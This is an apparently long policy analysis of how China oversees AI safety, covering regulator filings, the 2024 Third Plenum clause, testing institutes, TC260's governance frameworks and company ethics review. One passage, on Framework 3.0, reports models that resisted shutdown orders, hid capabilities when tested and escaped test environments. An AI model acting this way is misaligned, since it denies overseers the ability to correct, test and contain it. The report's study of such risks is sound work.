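Suppose a developer updates a large model and the new version gives wrong answers more confidently. A hospital's diagnostic tool, a bank's lending assistant and a school's marking program all run on that model. The health commission hears of a few odd diagnoses, the financial regulator of a few odd loans, and the education ministry of a few complaints from parents. Each regulator might reasonably treat its own cases as minor, and somebody has to see all three sets to notice that the model is at fault.

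The international comparison partly supports this objection. Ling and Ma conclude that American agencies are bound to react slowly to AI risks that fall outside any one agency's remit. They think Britain and China avoid the worst of this because one regulator takes the lead, which prevents serious gaps and excessive overlap. In Britain that regulator is the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, and in China it is the CAC. However, they did not measure gaps or overlap, and they set out to classify systems of governance, not to rank them.

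A lead regulator can fill only the gaps that fall within its own powers. The British office acts where a system processes personal data, and a model that helps someone write malicious software may process none. Britain had just decided against a new regulator, but it still decided it needed a new specialist body, and in 2023 it set up an AI Safety Institute to evaluate advanced models. The institute advised and did research but did not regulate. China could set up a similar body without changing its departments' powers.

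The CAC has a similar limit, since its generative AI measures exclude models that a developer uses only internally. Zhong Yiming described the general problem in *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026), an article for the prosecutors' newspaper. AI risks cross fields and departments, but in traditional lawmaking each department handles its own area, which easily leaves a "governance gap". Zhong found early agreement among scholars that China should neither expect one enormous law to solve everything nor let the technology develop without controls. That view is compatible with either a stronger CAC or a new authority.

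### What the filing figures show

Zhi and Dai both think China already has much of what it needs. Zhi pointed to the Civil Code, the Criminal Law, the laws on data and personal information, and the AI provisions the legislature recently added to the Cybersecurity Law. Departmental rules sit below these laws. The law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026) traces them from the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms to the 2026 rules on chatbots that imitate human companions.

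Filings with the CAC are the best available measure of how this system works in practice. If a company only connects its product to a model that someone else has already filed, it registers the product with the local cyberspace office instead. The list of filed services is separate from the CAC's longer registry of algorithms.

| Date | Generative AI services filed | Applications registered locally |
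|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The figures for 2025 come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Those for June and August come from two reports by the business news outlet Yicai, *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The latest figures come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

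Companies completed 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025. The CAC has also extended the procedure to new kinds of product. Between July and October it accepted ten services that run on phones, and by the end of October, about three months after the rules on companion-style chatbots took effect, it had accepted one such chatbot. This is good evidence that an existing regulator can handle a growing workload and adapt its procedures without a reorganisation.

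The procedure may also help with general-purpose models. An application must display the name of the model behind it and its filing or registration number. If a widely used model had a fault, officials could in principle use this information to find the hospital tools, lending assistants and marking programs that depend on it. They would still need someone to spot the fault and the authority to deal with each product.

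The figures count only successful filings, so they do not show that the services are safe. They leave out how many companies the CAC turned away, what its reviewers found, and how many services later caused harm. A customer service chatbot counts the same as one of the country's most capable models. The increase could come from more companies, better compliance or easier approval, which would have quite different implications for safety.

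Much depends on what companies have to test. In 2024, they assessed their own services, mostly by following a technical document from a national standards committee. According to Ng, the document suggested watching for models that deceive people, copy or modify themselves, or help with cyberattacks or biological or chemical weapons. But it had no concrete tests for these dangers, and the first draft of the standard based on it did not specify them. A company could therefore complete a filing that year without anybody checking whether its model would help make a weapon.

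Ng thought regulators worried about biological weapons could use the same procedure, by asking developers to add that risk to the self-assessments they already submit. This is the strongest form of Dai's argument about reuse, since adding a test to a procedure that companies know is quicker than building a new procedure. But the regulator would have to want the test and have staff who could judge the answers.

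Companies also complain about the existing system. In October 2026, a group at Zhejiang University published another expert draft of an AI law. According to Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026), scholars said the draft responded to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on smaller firms. Cheng had reported in 2024 that small AI companies generally knew little about the rules, and warned that giving every company the same duties could favor large ones. These complaints are evidence against the claim that the existing system works well, though a simpler filing procedure might address them better than a new authority.

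The rules' low legal rank is another weakness. Zeng Lin, a lawyer whom Zhong interviewed, explained that a court can use the generative AI measures to help decide how careful a company should have been, but cannot rely on them directly to decide whether training a model infringed copyright. Only better legislation could fix that, whichever body enforced it.

### Regulators' attention to content and growth

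A regulator tends to find the problems it was set up to look for. Ng observed in 2024 that Chinese AI regulation had focused on social stability and data security. Sheehan reported that the CAC has since taken up other risks. However, much of its visible enforcement still concerns content. By July 2026, the first stage of its campaign against unlawful AI applications had dealt with more than 14,000 products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026).

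Two cases that Zhong describes are typical. In August 2025, prosecutors in Shanghai's Xuhui district found that a company's model would draw soldiers smoking, tattooed or in revealing clothes, which they considered seriously damaging to the image of the armed forces. The next month, police punished a company selling AI training data for processing people's faces without the required privacy assessment. Existing authorities can evidently enforce rules on AI companies, including a training-data supplier that few users would hear of. In both cases, though, the rules were familiar ones on images and personal data, and officials did not have to find out whether a capable model could do something dangerous that it had not yet done.

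Wanting the industry to grow gives some officials the opposite reason to overlook risks. The Beijing government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity and Industrial* (2026) presents the city's filings as an economic achievement. It lists Beijing's more than 200 registered models, about 30 per cent of the national total, alongside the number of users and daily requests. Companies file through their local cyberspace office, so a city that competes on the number of filings has a reason to help weak applications pass.

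The central government may want leniency too. Ling and Ma, using robotaxis as their example, say it sometimes tolerates or even encourages loose enforcement while a technology develops, then tightens enforcement later. This can work when early mistakes are small and visible, but it is much riskier with a model that could cause serious harm the first time someone misuses it.

The existing departments are rather well suited to promoting the growth of AI. Zhao Jingwu and Zhou Ruijue of Beihang University, in their essay for Yang and colleagues, complained that legal research on AI had become preoccupied with preventing risk. They considered innovation the first purpose of an AI law and wanted the state to secure the supply of algorithms, computing power and data where the market failed to. The planning commission, the industry ministry and the data administration already do much of that work.

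A new authority would not necessarily pay more attention to dangerous capabilities, because it would answer to the same leaders and probably recruit from the same departments. That attention seems to depend most on having staff whose main job is to test models for serious harm and who can report bad results without damaging their careers. The CAC could employ such people, but the filing figures don't show how many it has.

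### What the 2023 reorganisation cost

The party and state reorganisation of 2023 is the best recent test of how much time it takes to set up a new body. It created the National Data Administration and split up some of the science ministry's work.

The government presented its institutional reform plan to the legislature on 7 March 2023, and the legislature approved it three days later, according to Backer's *国务院机构改革方案 (State Council Institutional Reform Plan) Approved by the National People's COngress* (2023). The data administration opened on 25 October, according to Xinhua's *China inaugurates national data administration* (2023). That was seven and a half months after the approval. The administration issued its first major policy document, a three-year plan for using data in 12 industries and fields, on 31 December. On the same timetable, an AI authority approved in March 2027 would open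 in late October and publish its first major plan around the end of the year.

The new administration ranked below a full ministry, according to Inside Privacy's *China Reveals Plan to Establish a National Data Bureau* (2023). It took over planning for "Digital China", the government's programme for a digital economy and society, along with the digitisation of public services and the promotion of smart cities. The CAC had previously done this work, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The planning commission also handed over some of its duties. The administration was to build data infrastructure and coordinate the sharing and use of data.

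The CAC kept its powers over data security and personal information. A company that wants to train a diagnostic model on hospital records may therefore deal with the data administration's data-sharing policies, the CAC's privacy rules and the health commission's rules on patient records. Han Kun's *“三年行动计划”发布* (2024) reports that the data administration issued its first major plan jointly with the CAC, the science and industry ministries, the financial regulator and others, 17 departments in all. The reorganisation gave data policy a clearer leader, but that leader still needed the other departments' agreement.

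The 2023 reform mostly took work away from the science ministry. Xiao Jie, then secretary-general of the State Council, told the legislature in *关于国务院机构改革方案的说明* (2023) that China faced severe international competition in technology and attempts to contain it, and had to organise its scientific efforts better. The ministry was to concentrate on strategy, coordination and checking that others carried out policy. According to the text of the plan in Zhengzhou Evening News (2023), rural science moved to the agriculture ministry, and planning for science in social development moved to the planning commission, the environment ministry and the health commission, among others. The industry ministry received high-tech industry, science parks and the technology market.

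The science ministry may have gained influence over other departments by serving as the office of the party's science commission, even though it lost programmes of its own. The transfer of high-tech policy to the industry ministry probably helps explain why that ministry took over the lead on AI ethics reviews. If so, the reorganisation was still affecting companies three years later, when the review rules took effect.

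However, the reorganisation did not stop the government from making AI rules. The planning commission and the science ministry signed the generative AI measures in July 2023, in the middle of the changes. This is evidence against the argument that a reorganisation would paralyse AI regulation.

One answer is that the data administration took on planning and coordination, which can wait a few months without much harm, while an AI authority would take over filings, inspections and penalties. More than 60 services complete their filings each month, so even a short interruption would delay many launches, and an official about to lose a case to another agency has little reason to finish it. The government could reduce the disruption by moving the CAC's AI staff together with their files, or by letting the CAC complete the cases it had opened. Creating a new authority would therefore slow work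 temporarily, perhaps for a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on how long the authority would last and how much better it would be.

### A structure for a technology that keeps changing

Those who would wait also argue that nobody can yet know what kind of authority AI will need. Several of the experts Zhong interviewed mentioned the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a new technology is easy to control but its dangers are hard to foresee, and by the time they are clear, the technology has spread and become difficult to control.

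Yao used the EU's privacy law to illustrate the risk of moving too early. Other countries copied it, but their versions often took effect just as the EU began to see problems with the original, and by then those countries could do little to change them. Zheng made a similar point about China's Civil Code. It leaves many questions open even though its subject is centuries old, and he thought an AI law would have to leave far more open.

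This is a good reason to keep detailed rules out of a statute but a weaker reason to avoid creating an agency, because an agency can rewrite its own rules without going back to the legislature. A single regulator might do so faster than seven departments that have to agree on every change. But the departments have been quick so far. The CAC and five others issued the rules on companion chatbots within a few years of such products becoming popular.

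Supporters of waiting tend to overlook the second half of the dilemma, which is that existing arrangements become harder to change. Departments that regulate AI for another five years will build their own procedures, budgets and expert staff around it and will defend them, and companies will have adapted to those procedures. A single authority that would be inconvenient to create in 2027 could be close to impossible to create in 2032, even if everyone by then agreed that China needed one.

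Supporters of a gradual approach would use the time to learn from local trials, as China has often done before making national policy. By 2024, Ng and colleagues had found six provincial-level governments with policies on large models or artificial general intelligence. Some included safety testing and ethics, but the policies were mainly about development. In July 2026, Xiamen and Hangzhou published draft regulations for comment, both intended to promote the AI industry. Outlook magazine's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) nonetheless describes local AI legislation as preparing the way for more forward-looking safety supervision.

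Local trials can work well for products that stay in one place. Several cities let companies test robotaxis, and Beijing then used the experience to write a local regulation with safety requirements. If a trial went badly, the cars were all in one city. A chatbot developed in Hangzhou serves users all over the country from its first day, so a city can't test a different way of supervising it without deciding for the rest of the country.

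## What the Third Plenum decided about AI safety oversight

In July 2024 the Third Plenum of the Communist Party's Central Committee called for an oversight system for AI safety. A Third Plenum is held about once every five years to set the country's economic and social programme, and officials at every level have to act on its decisions. The 2024 decision committed China to such a system but left open whether it would need a new organisation.

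### The clause and its place in the decision

The Chinese clause is 建立人工智能安全监管制度 (*jianli rengong zhineng anquan jianguan zhidu*). In the official English version, China will "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) translates the clause more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system."

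The clause comes at the end of item 51 of the decision's 60 items, in the part on national security. Item 51 is about public safety and also covers disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and drugs, biological risks and, just before AI, cybersecurity. Because the clause appears alongside these topics, Sheehan concluded that the leaders had in mind large-scale threats to the public, comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics. He was confident that they did not mean the content that chatbots produce, because the decision deals with that elsewhere. China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, quotes that separate line, which calls for better mechanisms to develop and manage generative AI.

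The distinction affects who should be in charge. The CAC built its AI rules around online content, so it would be the obvious body to run a system for overseeing content, but a less obvious choice for preventing an AI failure that shuts down a power grid. However, the clause's position in the decision doesn't rule the CAC out, because the same sentence covers cybersecurity, where the CAC already coordinates other departments.

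### What the words mean

In item 51, the Central Committee used a verb for making something new, *jianli* (建立, "establish"), only for AI safety. Elsewhere in the item, it wanted to improve, refine or strengthen arrangements that China already had. The CAC's generative AI measures had been in force for almost a year by the time of the plenum, so the Central Committee probably did not think they amounted to the system it wanted.

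The party's translators rendered the ambiguous word *anquan* (安全) as both "safety" and "security" in item 51. They wrote "public security" in the heading, "safety" for workplaces, food and drugs, and "biosafety and biosecurity" for the single Chinese term 生物安全. For AI they chose "safety" alone, although they could have used both words. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year, notes that official translations of some earlier documents had used "security". The choice of "safety" is fairly good evidence that the translators understood the clause to be about accidents and loss of control more than about enemies. But Chinese officials work from the Chinese text, which remains ambiguous.

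*Jianguan* (监管) combines the words for supervising and managing. It is the usual word for what financial and drug regulators do, including inspections, permits and penalties, so it is stronger than the English "oversight" may suggest. But it describes an activity, which any department with the right powers can carry out.

The word *zhidu* (制度) matters most for the choice between a new authority and the existing departments. A *zhidu* is a settled set of rules and procedures, such as China's household registration or its filing of algorithms. An organisation would normally be called a *jigou* (机构), and the way organisations divide authority among themselves is a *tizhi* (体制). The Central Committee used *tizhi* for cybersecurity in the first half of the same sentence, then switched to *zhidu* for AI. The switch may be only stylistic, but it would be strange to call an agency a *zhidu*.

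English versions sometimes obscure this. Two economists at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, Zhang and Li, published an article titled *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China* (2025). "Regulator" suggests an agency, but the Chinese title uses *jianguan zhidu*, the same term as the decision.

The party can be much more explicit when it wants a new body. The Central Committee's 2013 Third Plenum decision called for a national security commission and announced a leading group on reform. The 2024 decision has no such explicit call for an AI regulator, which weakens the case for reading it as a request for one.

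### How the party explained the clause

The fullest official explanation comes from a party study guide, *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*. Parts of it are available in Chinese and English on Interpret: China. Two publishing houses, one under the party's propaganda department and the other under its personnel department, compiled it to help officials understand and carry out the decision. Its 97th question is why China should establish the AI oversight system.

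The guide gives three reasons. First, AI is developing quickly and may affect jobs, privacy, law, ethics and the norms of international relations. Second, good economic growth requires China to govern AI while developing it, instead of repeating the old mistake of "development first, governance later". Third, China wants to help lead global AI governance, which other countries are already working on.

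The first reason makes the clause much broader than its place in the decision suggests. Lost jobs and invaded privacy have little in common with epidemics, and different departments handle them. Labour officials and diplomats could each find a role for their own ministries in this explanation.

The three reasons explain why China needs a system but not who should run it. Elsewhere, the guide uses the same term, *jianguan zhidu*, in a question about the social credit system, which tracks whether companies and people keep their obligations. The answer to that question does list practical steps: faster legislation, more sharing of credit information, better rewards and penalties, a market for credit services, and public education. It does not include a new agency. This supports reading *zhidu* as rules, but only modestly, because departments were already in charge of social credit.

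The guide's foreign examples also suggest that the leadership was not preparing officials for a new organisation. The guide mentions American safety standards, European regulations and the summit that Britain held in 2023. It omits the British and American AI safety institutes and the EU's AI Office, which all existed by the time of the plenum and would have been convenient precedents for such an organisation.

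An article in *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper, was closer to foreign discussions of AI safety. According to Sheehan, it stressed the risks of large models and called for research into "frontier safety technology" and ways to keep general-purpose models controllable. Sheehan thought the two explanations gave a mixed picture of which risks the party meant.

No senior official appears to have explained in public which body should oversee AI safety. Concordia AI reports that Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, speaking at Davos in January 2025, compared AI safety measures to the brakes on a car and worried about disorderly competition. His comparison supports having safety measures but doesn't indicate who should put them in place and check them.

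### A regulator, an institute or stronger rules

China has three plausible ways to carry out the clause. It could create a regulator, set up a technical institute to test advanced models, or have existing bodies write and enforce stronger rules.

A new regulator would fit the Plenum's wording. *Jianli* ("establish") suggests something new, and *jianguan* ("supervision and regulation") covers everything a regulator does. Some of the neighbouring subjects have specialised national bodies, such as the drug regulator and the emergency management ministry. Sheehan told Colville, in *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (2024), that the Politburo and the Central Committee wanted to be more directly involved in AI and no longer saw it mainly as a matter of public opinion that they could leave to the CAC. Leaders with this view might prefer a new body to an enlarged CAC.

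China could equally keep the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) as the regulator and supervise it more closely. The precedents are mixed, because several departments share responsibility for food safety. The Plenum's text therefore permits a new regulator but does not call for one, and supporters of a new regulator have to rely on the practical arguments that Zhou Hui and others make.

The clause offers less support for a technical institute like those in Britain and the United States. Sheehan wrote in August 2024 that creating a similar body in China would be an even stronger sign of the party's intentions than giving more power to existing laboratories. Rumours that the government was considering one had circulated all year, but there had been no official statement.

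Such institutes test models but do not regulate companies, so one could be only part of a *jianguan* system. The *People's Daily* article is the best evidence for an institute because it called for research that an institute could do, but university laboratories could do that research too. China later settled on the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) treats it as the country's counterpart to the foreign institutes.

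Stronger rules from existing bodies fit the wording best, because a *zhidu* is made of rules. Zhang and Li are the clearest example of scholars who read the clause this way. They want the government to lead, with help from markets and social groups, and the regulators to combine their efforts. They also recommend a "1+N" system, which normally means one general document with several specific ones under it. They don't propose a new agency in their abstract.

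Existing bodies could also build on the CAC's filing procedure, though they would have to add tests for the dangers that item 51 seems to be about. According to Concordia AI, CAC officials get access to a generative AI model before its public launch and check how it performs, and both the provincial and national offices must approve the filing.

The verb is the main difficulty for this interpretation. If the Central Committee had only wanted the CAC to extend its current work, it could have called for strengthening existing rules, as it did for almost everything else in item 51. The most natural reading is probably that it wanted a new set of rules on serious AI dangers, run at first by existing bodies. That would fit the Scholars' Draft somewhat better than the Model AI Law, but a later law could still put a national authority in charge of the same rules.

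### How later plans restated the task

At the start of 2025, Concordia AI was certain the party would carry out the clause but unsure whether this would change China's institutions. Later documents contain more detail about the work than about who should do it. The table relies mainly on aisafetychina, Concordia AI's newsletter, for its account of the legislature's annual meeting in March 2026.

| Date | Document or event | What it adds on AI safety |
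|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | NDRC report to the legislature | Safety and ethics should be part of AI research and use |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session on AI | Monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030 | Risk management over AI's whole life cycle; stronger algorithm registration and security assessment; better laws and ethics guidelines |
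| March 2026 | Government work report | "Improving AI governance" |
| March 2026 | NDRC report to the legislature | Faster work on a framework to prevent and control AI safety risks; progress on AI legislation |

The Politburo session of 25 April 2025 links the plenum to the Five-Year Plan. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, describes such sessions as regular two-hour meetings at which the top leaders study a subject Xi Jinping considers a priority. The subject of this one was AI, and Xi gave the concluding remarks. According to aisafetychina, the plan's language on monitoring, warnings and emergencies closely follows what he said. Emergency response also fits the plenum's treatment of AI as a public safety matter.

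The plan's main tools, however, already existed in China. Strengthening algorithm registration and security assessment would give the CAC more work. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, observed in DigiChina's forum on the plan that regulation features prominently in its chapter on emerging industries. This is further evidence that the planners were thinking about rules, although rules can promote an industry's growth as well as restrain it.

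The plan is also vague about AI risks, and its only concrete examples are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. Sheehan had told Colville in 2024 that the new idea of AI safety concerned loss of human control and other catastrophic risks, and that deepfakes would fall outside it. Either the planners meant something broader than he did, or they picked examples that most officials would recognise. Yet the plan calls for China to explore ways to develop artificial general intelligence, which could make the catastrophic risks more immediate.

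The government work report, which Premier Li Qiang delivered, is the least specific of the three documents from 2026. It was the first government work report to call for better AI governance, which shows that the subject had become more important, but it assigns no department a specific task.

The NDRC's report is more specific, but it probably does not settle who is responsible. The NDRC presents the report every year on behalf of the State Council, and the report covers the whole government's work, so a task in it may belong to another department. The NDRC is a plausible candidate to lead the work on the framework because it appears to coordinate AI policy, but the CAC is also plausible because it has experience with rules and enforcement.

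aisafetychina mentions no responsible body in its discussion of the plan or either report. Nor did the ministers who spoke to the press at the meeting claim the task, by its account. Li Lecheng, the industry minister, emphasised safety and said that AI must remain under human control. He Rong, the justice minister, promised faster research and legislation. The science minister, Yin Hejun, listed AI among the technologies that needed more research, while the NDRC's head, Zheng Shanjie, cited a forecast that AI-related industries would produce more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030. Each of them described AI mostly in terms of what their own department already did.

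### Why the party can set a task without assigning it

The Third Plenum's decision contains more than 300 reform measures, on subjects from pensions to the army. The Central Committee uses a document like this to agree on what should change, and others divide up the work later. The Central Committee evidently expected that to happen here, since item 60 of the decision calls on the party to "designate competent departments" for each reform and define their responsibilities clearly.

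After the Third Plenum of 2013, the party's new leading group on reform approved a division of tasks among central departments at its first meeting, in January 2014. Such task lists usually stay internal, so the party may already have given the AI task to a department without announcing it, as it apparently did when it asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy.

Even if the Central Committee had named the industry ministry in item 51, the ministry would still have needed a law or a State Council instrument before it could refuse permission for a dangerous model.

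Not naming a responsible body probably also made the text easier to agree on. Sheehan described several parts of the state competing to lead on AI and thought creating a new body would take a good deal of bargaining. The CAC, the NDRC and the industry and science ministries could all support the sentence because it took no authority away from any of them.

The disadvantage is that several departments can present their own work as the system the plenum called for. In September 2024, less than two months after the plenum, a standards committee linked to the CAC published the first AI Safety Governance Framework, and China Media Project treated it as an early sign of what the new system would look like. The framework is not binding. A second version followed a year later, and *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found in it growing concern about the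 abuse of open-source models.

In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry jointly issued guidance on AI agents, according to the CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026). All three have a claim to build the oversight system the plenum called for. Their joint work is consistent with the party wanting existing departments to build it, but also with the party not having decided who should lead. The Central Committee set 2029 as the deadline for all the reforms in the decision, which leaves about three years to settle the question.

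## Which bodies carry out AI safety oversight now

Until the party builds the oversight system that the Third Plenum called for, existing bodies oversee AI safety. Some can give a developer orders and some know how to test an advanced model, but hardly any can do both. The table lists seven things an oversight system has to do and who did them in late 2026.

| Function | Who does it | Legal basis | Can it compel a developer? | What is missing |
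|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Research institutes; the CAC checks public services before launch | None for the institutes; the generative AI measures for the CAC | The institutes cannot; the CAC can | Regular expert testing for the worst dangers |
| Setting standards | TC260, a national standards committee | Standardisation law | Only where a regulator or a binding rule relies on the standard | Binding force for the main safety document |
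| Reviewing ethics | Companies' own committees, sometimes with outside experts | The 2026 ethics measures | A committee can stop a project in its own company | Outside review of weapons-related abilities |
| Receiving incident reports | Cyberspace offices, police and industry regulators | Cybersecurity Law and CAC rules | Yes, after an incident | A duty to report dangerous test results |
| Emergency response | The CAC, the police, the industry ministry and their technical teams | Cybersecurity Law and emergency plans | Yes, for attacks and network failures | A system designed for AI |
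| Ordering a model withdrawn | The CAC and other departments | The generative AI measures and older laws | Yes, for public services in China | A way to recall downloaded copies |
| Dealing with foreign counterparts | The foreign and science ministries; an association of institutes | Assignments from the government | No | A body with technical skill and authority |

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

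The CAC comes closest to having both the power and the opportunity to test. Its officials can test a public generative AI service before launch, when the company files it with the agency. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 Asia Society paper on planned AI safety talks between China and the United States, describes filing as the main clearance procedure for such services. The CAC could therefore keep a dangerous chatbot off the Chinese market.

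The CAC might not notice the danger, though. In 2024 the technical document behind companies' assessments mentioned biological weapons but had no test for them. According to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state radio report, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said in September 2026 that China still needed experts to test regularly for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to check how strong models' safeguards are. Safeguards matter a great deal for weapons, because the safety of a model that knows enough biology to help a scientist depends on its refusing dangerous requests.

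Most of the technical skill is in research institutes. The industry ministry's academy, CAICT, has tested AI products since 2018. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, an October 2024 survey of Chinese bodies that resemble foreign AI safety institutes, describes CAICT's testing platform, Fangsheng. The platform mainly checks what models write for problems such as gender bias, violence and offences against "public order and morality". It also tests for answers that request rights for the model or express hostility to humans. These tests may reflect some concern about losing control of AI.

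Companies take part in CAICT's tests partly because a good score helps them sell their products. This gives CAICT plenty of models to test, but a company with a worrying model can choose not to take part. CAICT also manages an industry alliance, through which 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments in December 2024. The commitments resembled those that developers from several countries had made at a summit in Seoul that year.

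It is hard to know how much the promises changed companies' behavior. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. They also noted that DeepSeek was absent from a second round of the Chinese commitments in July 2025. A reader commented on the article that the second round was only a plan for future work. The reader added that DeepSeek and others had just published accounts of how they carried out the first round, though these would be self-reports.

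Among Chinese institutions, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, has done the work most similar to British and American testing. One of its earlier test sets contains requests for help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. In July 2025, the laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of the most advanced models, along with test results for Chinese and foreign models. Elmgren and his co-authors considered this a significant step because earlier Chinese work had rarely examined whether models deceive people strategically or help spread weapons. But developers do not have to give the laboratory their models or act on its results, and its main purpose is to support the AI industry.

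The industry ministry is adding another set of tests. In July 2026 a research centre under the ministry invited companies and experts to help build a safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists the benchmark's six dimensions as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Weapons are not one of these dimensions, but they could be among the 31 specific risks the benchmark will cover. The ministry already has CAICT, so testing can be duplicated within one ministry as well as between several, and a national authority would not automatically prevent this.

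In the preface to its January 2026 report on AI safety governance, CAICT acknowledged that testing was becoming harder and that traditional management methods did not suit AI well.

Outsiders can check very little of this. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the firm could match published safety results to only 31 of them, and only nine had results by launch. The companies may have run more tests privately, and many of the 857 were probably minor versions that posed little danger, so the count is better evidence of secrecy than of neglect. Still, a regulator relying on published results would learn almost nothing.

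### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260, the committee for cybersecurity standards, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* on 9 September 2024. The committee presented it as a way to build consensus among governments, companies, researchers and others. The framework divides risks into three groups: those from the technology itself, such as biased or unexplainable results; those from its use, such as deepfakes or help with nuclear and biological weapons; and wider effects, from lost jobs to an AI that escapes human control.

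Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, an article in the Chinese technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, compares the first version to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual. The second version has more than 30 measures for developers and users, including rolling a model back to an earlier version and keeping records of what a system does. It also begins to grade risks by severity. Sheehan and Singer also thought it showed rising concern about loss of control over AI.

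TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, released on 14 September 2026, goes further. It describes models that kept working after an order to shut down, models that hid what they could do when they recognised a test, and models that broke out of a test environment into real computer systems. The preface warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement and that people might not be able to predict or control where this leads. Foreign AI safety institutes study similar concerns. The framework nevertheless calls innovation the first priority.

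The CAC has guided the work, though the drafters have changed. The national computer emergency response team, CNCERT, organised the drafting of version 2.0 with AI institutes and companies. For version 3.0, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre, where Wang works, among the drafters. Geopolitechs argues that the CAC has avoided rushing out binding rules and uses TC260's yearly updates to keep its influence. This seems plausible, because the CAC can publish a technical document without getting six other departments to sign it.

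A company can ignore the framework without breaking the law. It could still matter if the CAC asked about it during filing or a later regulation referred to it. Something similar happened with the document companies used for their assessments in 2024, which TC260 wrote as technical guidance and then began turning into a national standard. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system in which companies test their own models, outside bodies verify the results, and regulators do spot checks. This division of work would be sensible, but regulators would need the right to demand access to any advanced model, including unreleased ones.

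### The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law

The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. Article 20 of the amended law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to support AI research, training data and computing power, improve ethical rules, and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and *anquan* supervision. This puts AI oversight in a national law, which ranks above the CAC's measures.

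But Article 20 is a statement of policy. It assigns responsibility to "the State", as the clause on critical AI in the Scholars' Draft does, and names no department. It places no duty on developers and sets no penalty of its own. An official could not rely on it alone to inspect an unreleased model.

The article still helps the existing departments a little, because they already enforce the Cybersecurity Law and could cite the article when they write new rules. There is little sign yet that it has changed enforcement. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) links this year's stricter enforcement to labels on AI-generated content and new rules for particular sectors.

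### Ethics review inside companies

The ethics measures that the industry ministry and nine other agencies published in April 2026 cover research inside companies, which the CAC's generative AI measures leave out. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* contains a full translation. The measures apply to AI research and development that may create ethical risks to life and health, public order, human dignity and other interests. Before such work begins, the project's leader must apply to the organisation's ethics committee with a technical plan, a risk assessment and an emergency plan.

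The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it. It must usually recheck an approved project at least once a year, and under Article 17 it can suspend or end the work if the risks change. A small company without a suitable committee can pay an outside service centre to do the review. Local governments or ministries supervise these centres.

Three kinds of project need a second review by experts whom officials bring together:

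- systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise people
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings where safety or health is at risk

The experts have 30 days to examine the committee's opinion. The committee then makes the final decision based on their advice, and checks the project at least every six months. The measures leave unclear what happens if the committee disagrees with the experts.

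None of the three categories covers weapons or cyberattacks. A large chatbot would probably need the second review because it can influence opinion, so the experts might discover a dangerous ability while looking for something else. However, the chatbot might not get that review, because Article 26 lets projects skip it when another procedure, such as filing a generative AI service, already covers ethics. This spares companies a duplicate review but makes safety depend on how well the CAC's procedure covers the same risks.

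The industry and science ministries can change the list together with other departments, without waiting for the legislature. Adding models that may help make weapons would be one of the quickest improvements China could make under its present system. Officials would then have to find experts in both AI and biology, and some provinces might have very few.

Several departments supervise the reviews. The science ministry coordinates research ethics in general, the industry ministry leads on AI, and other departments supervise their own industries. The measures set no fines of their own. Article 32 refers officials to the laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress, so officials must find a breach of one of those laws before they can punish a company for a careless review.

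### Incidents, emergencies and withdrawals

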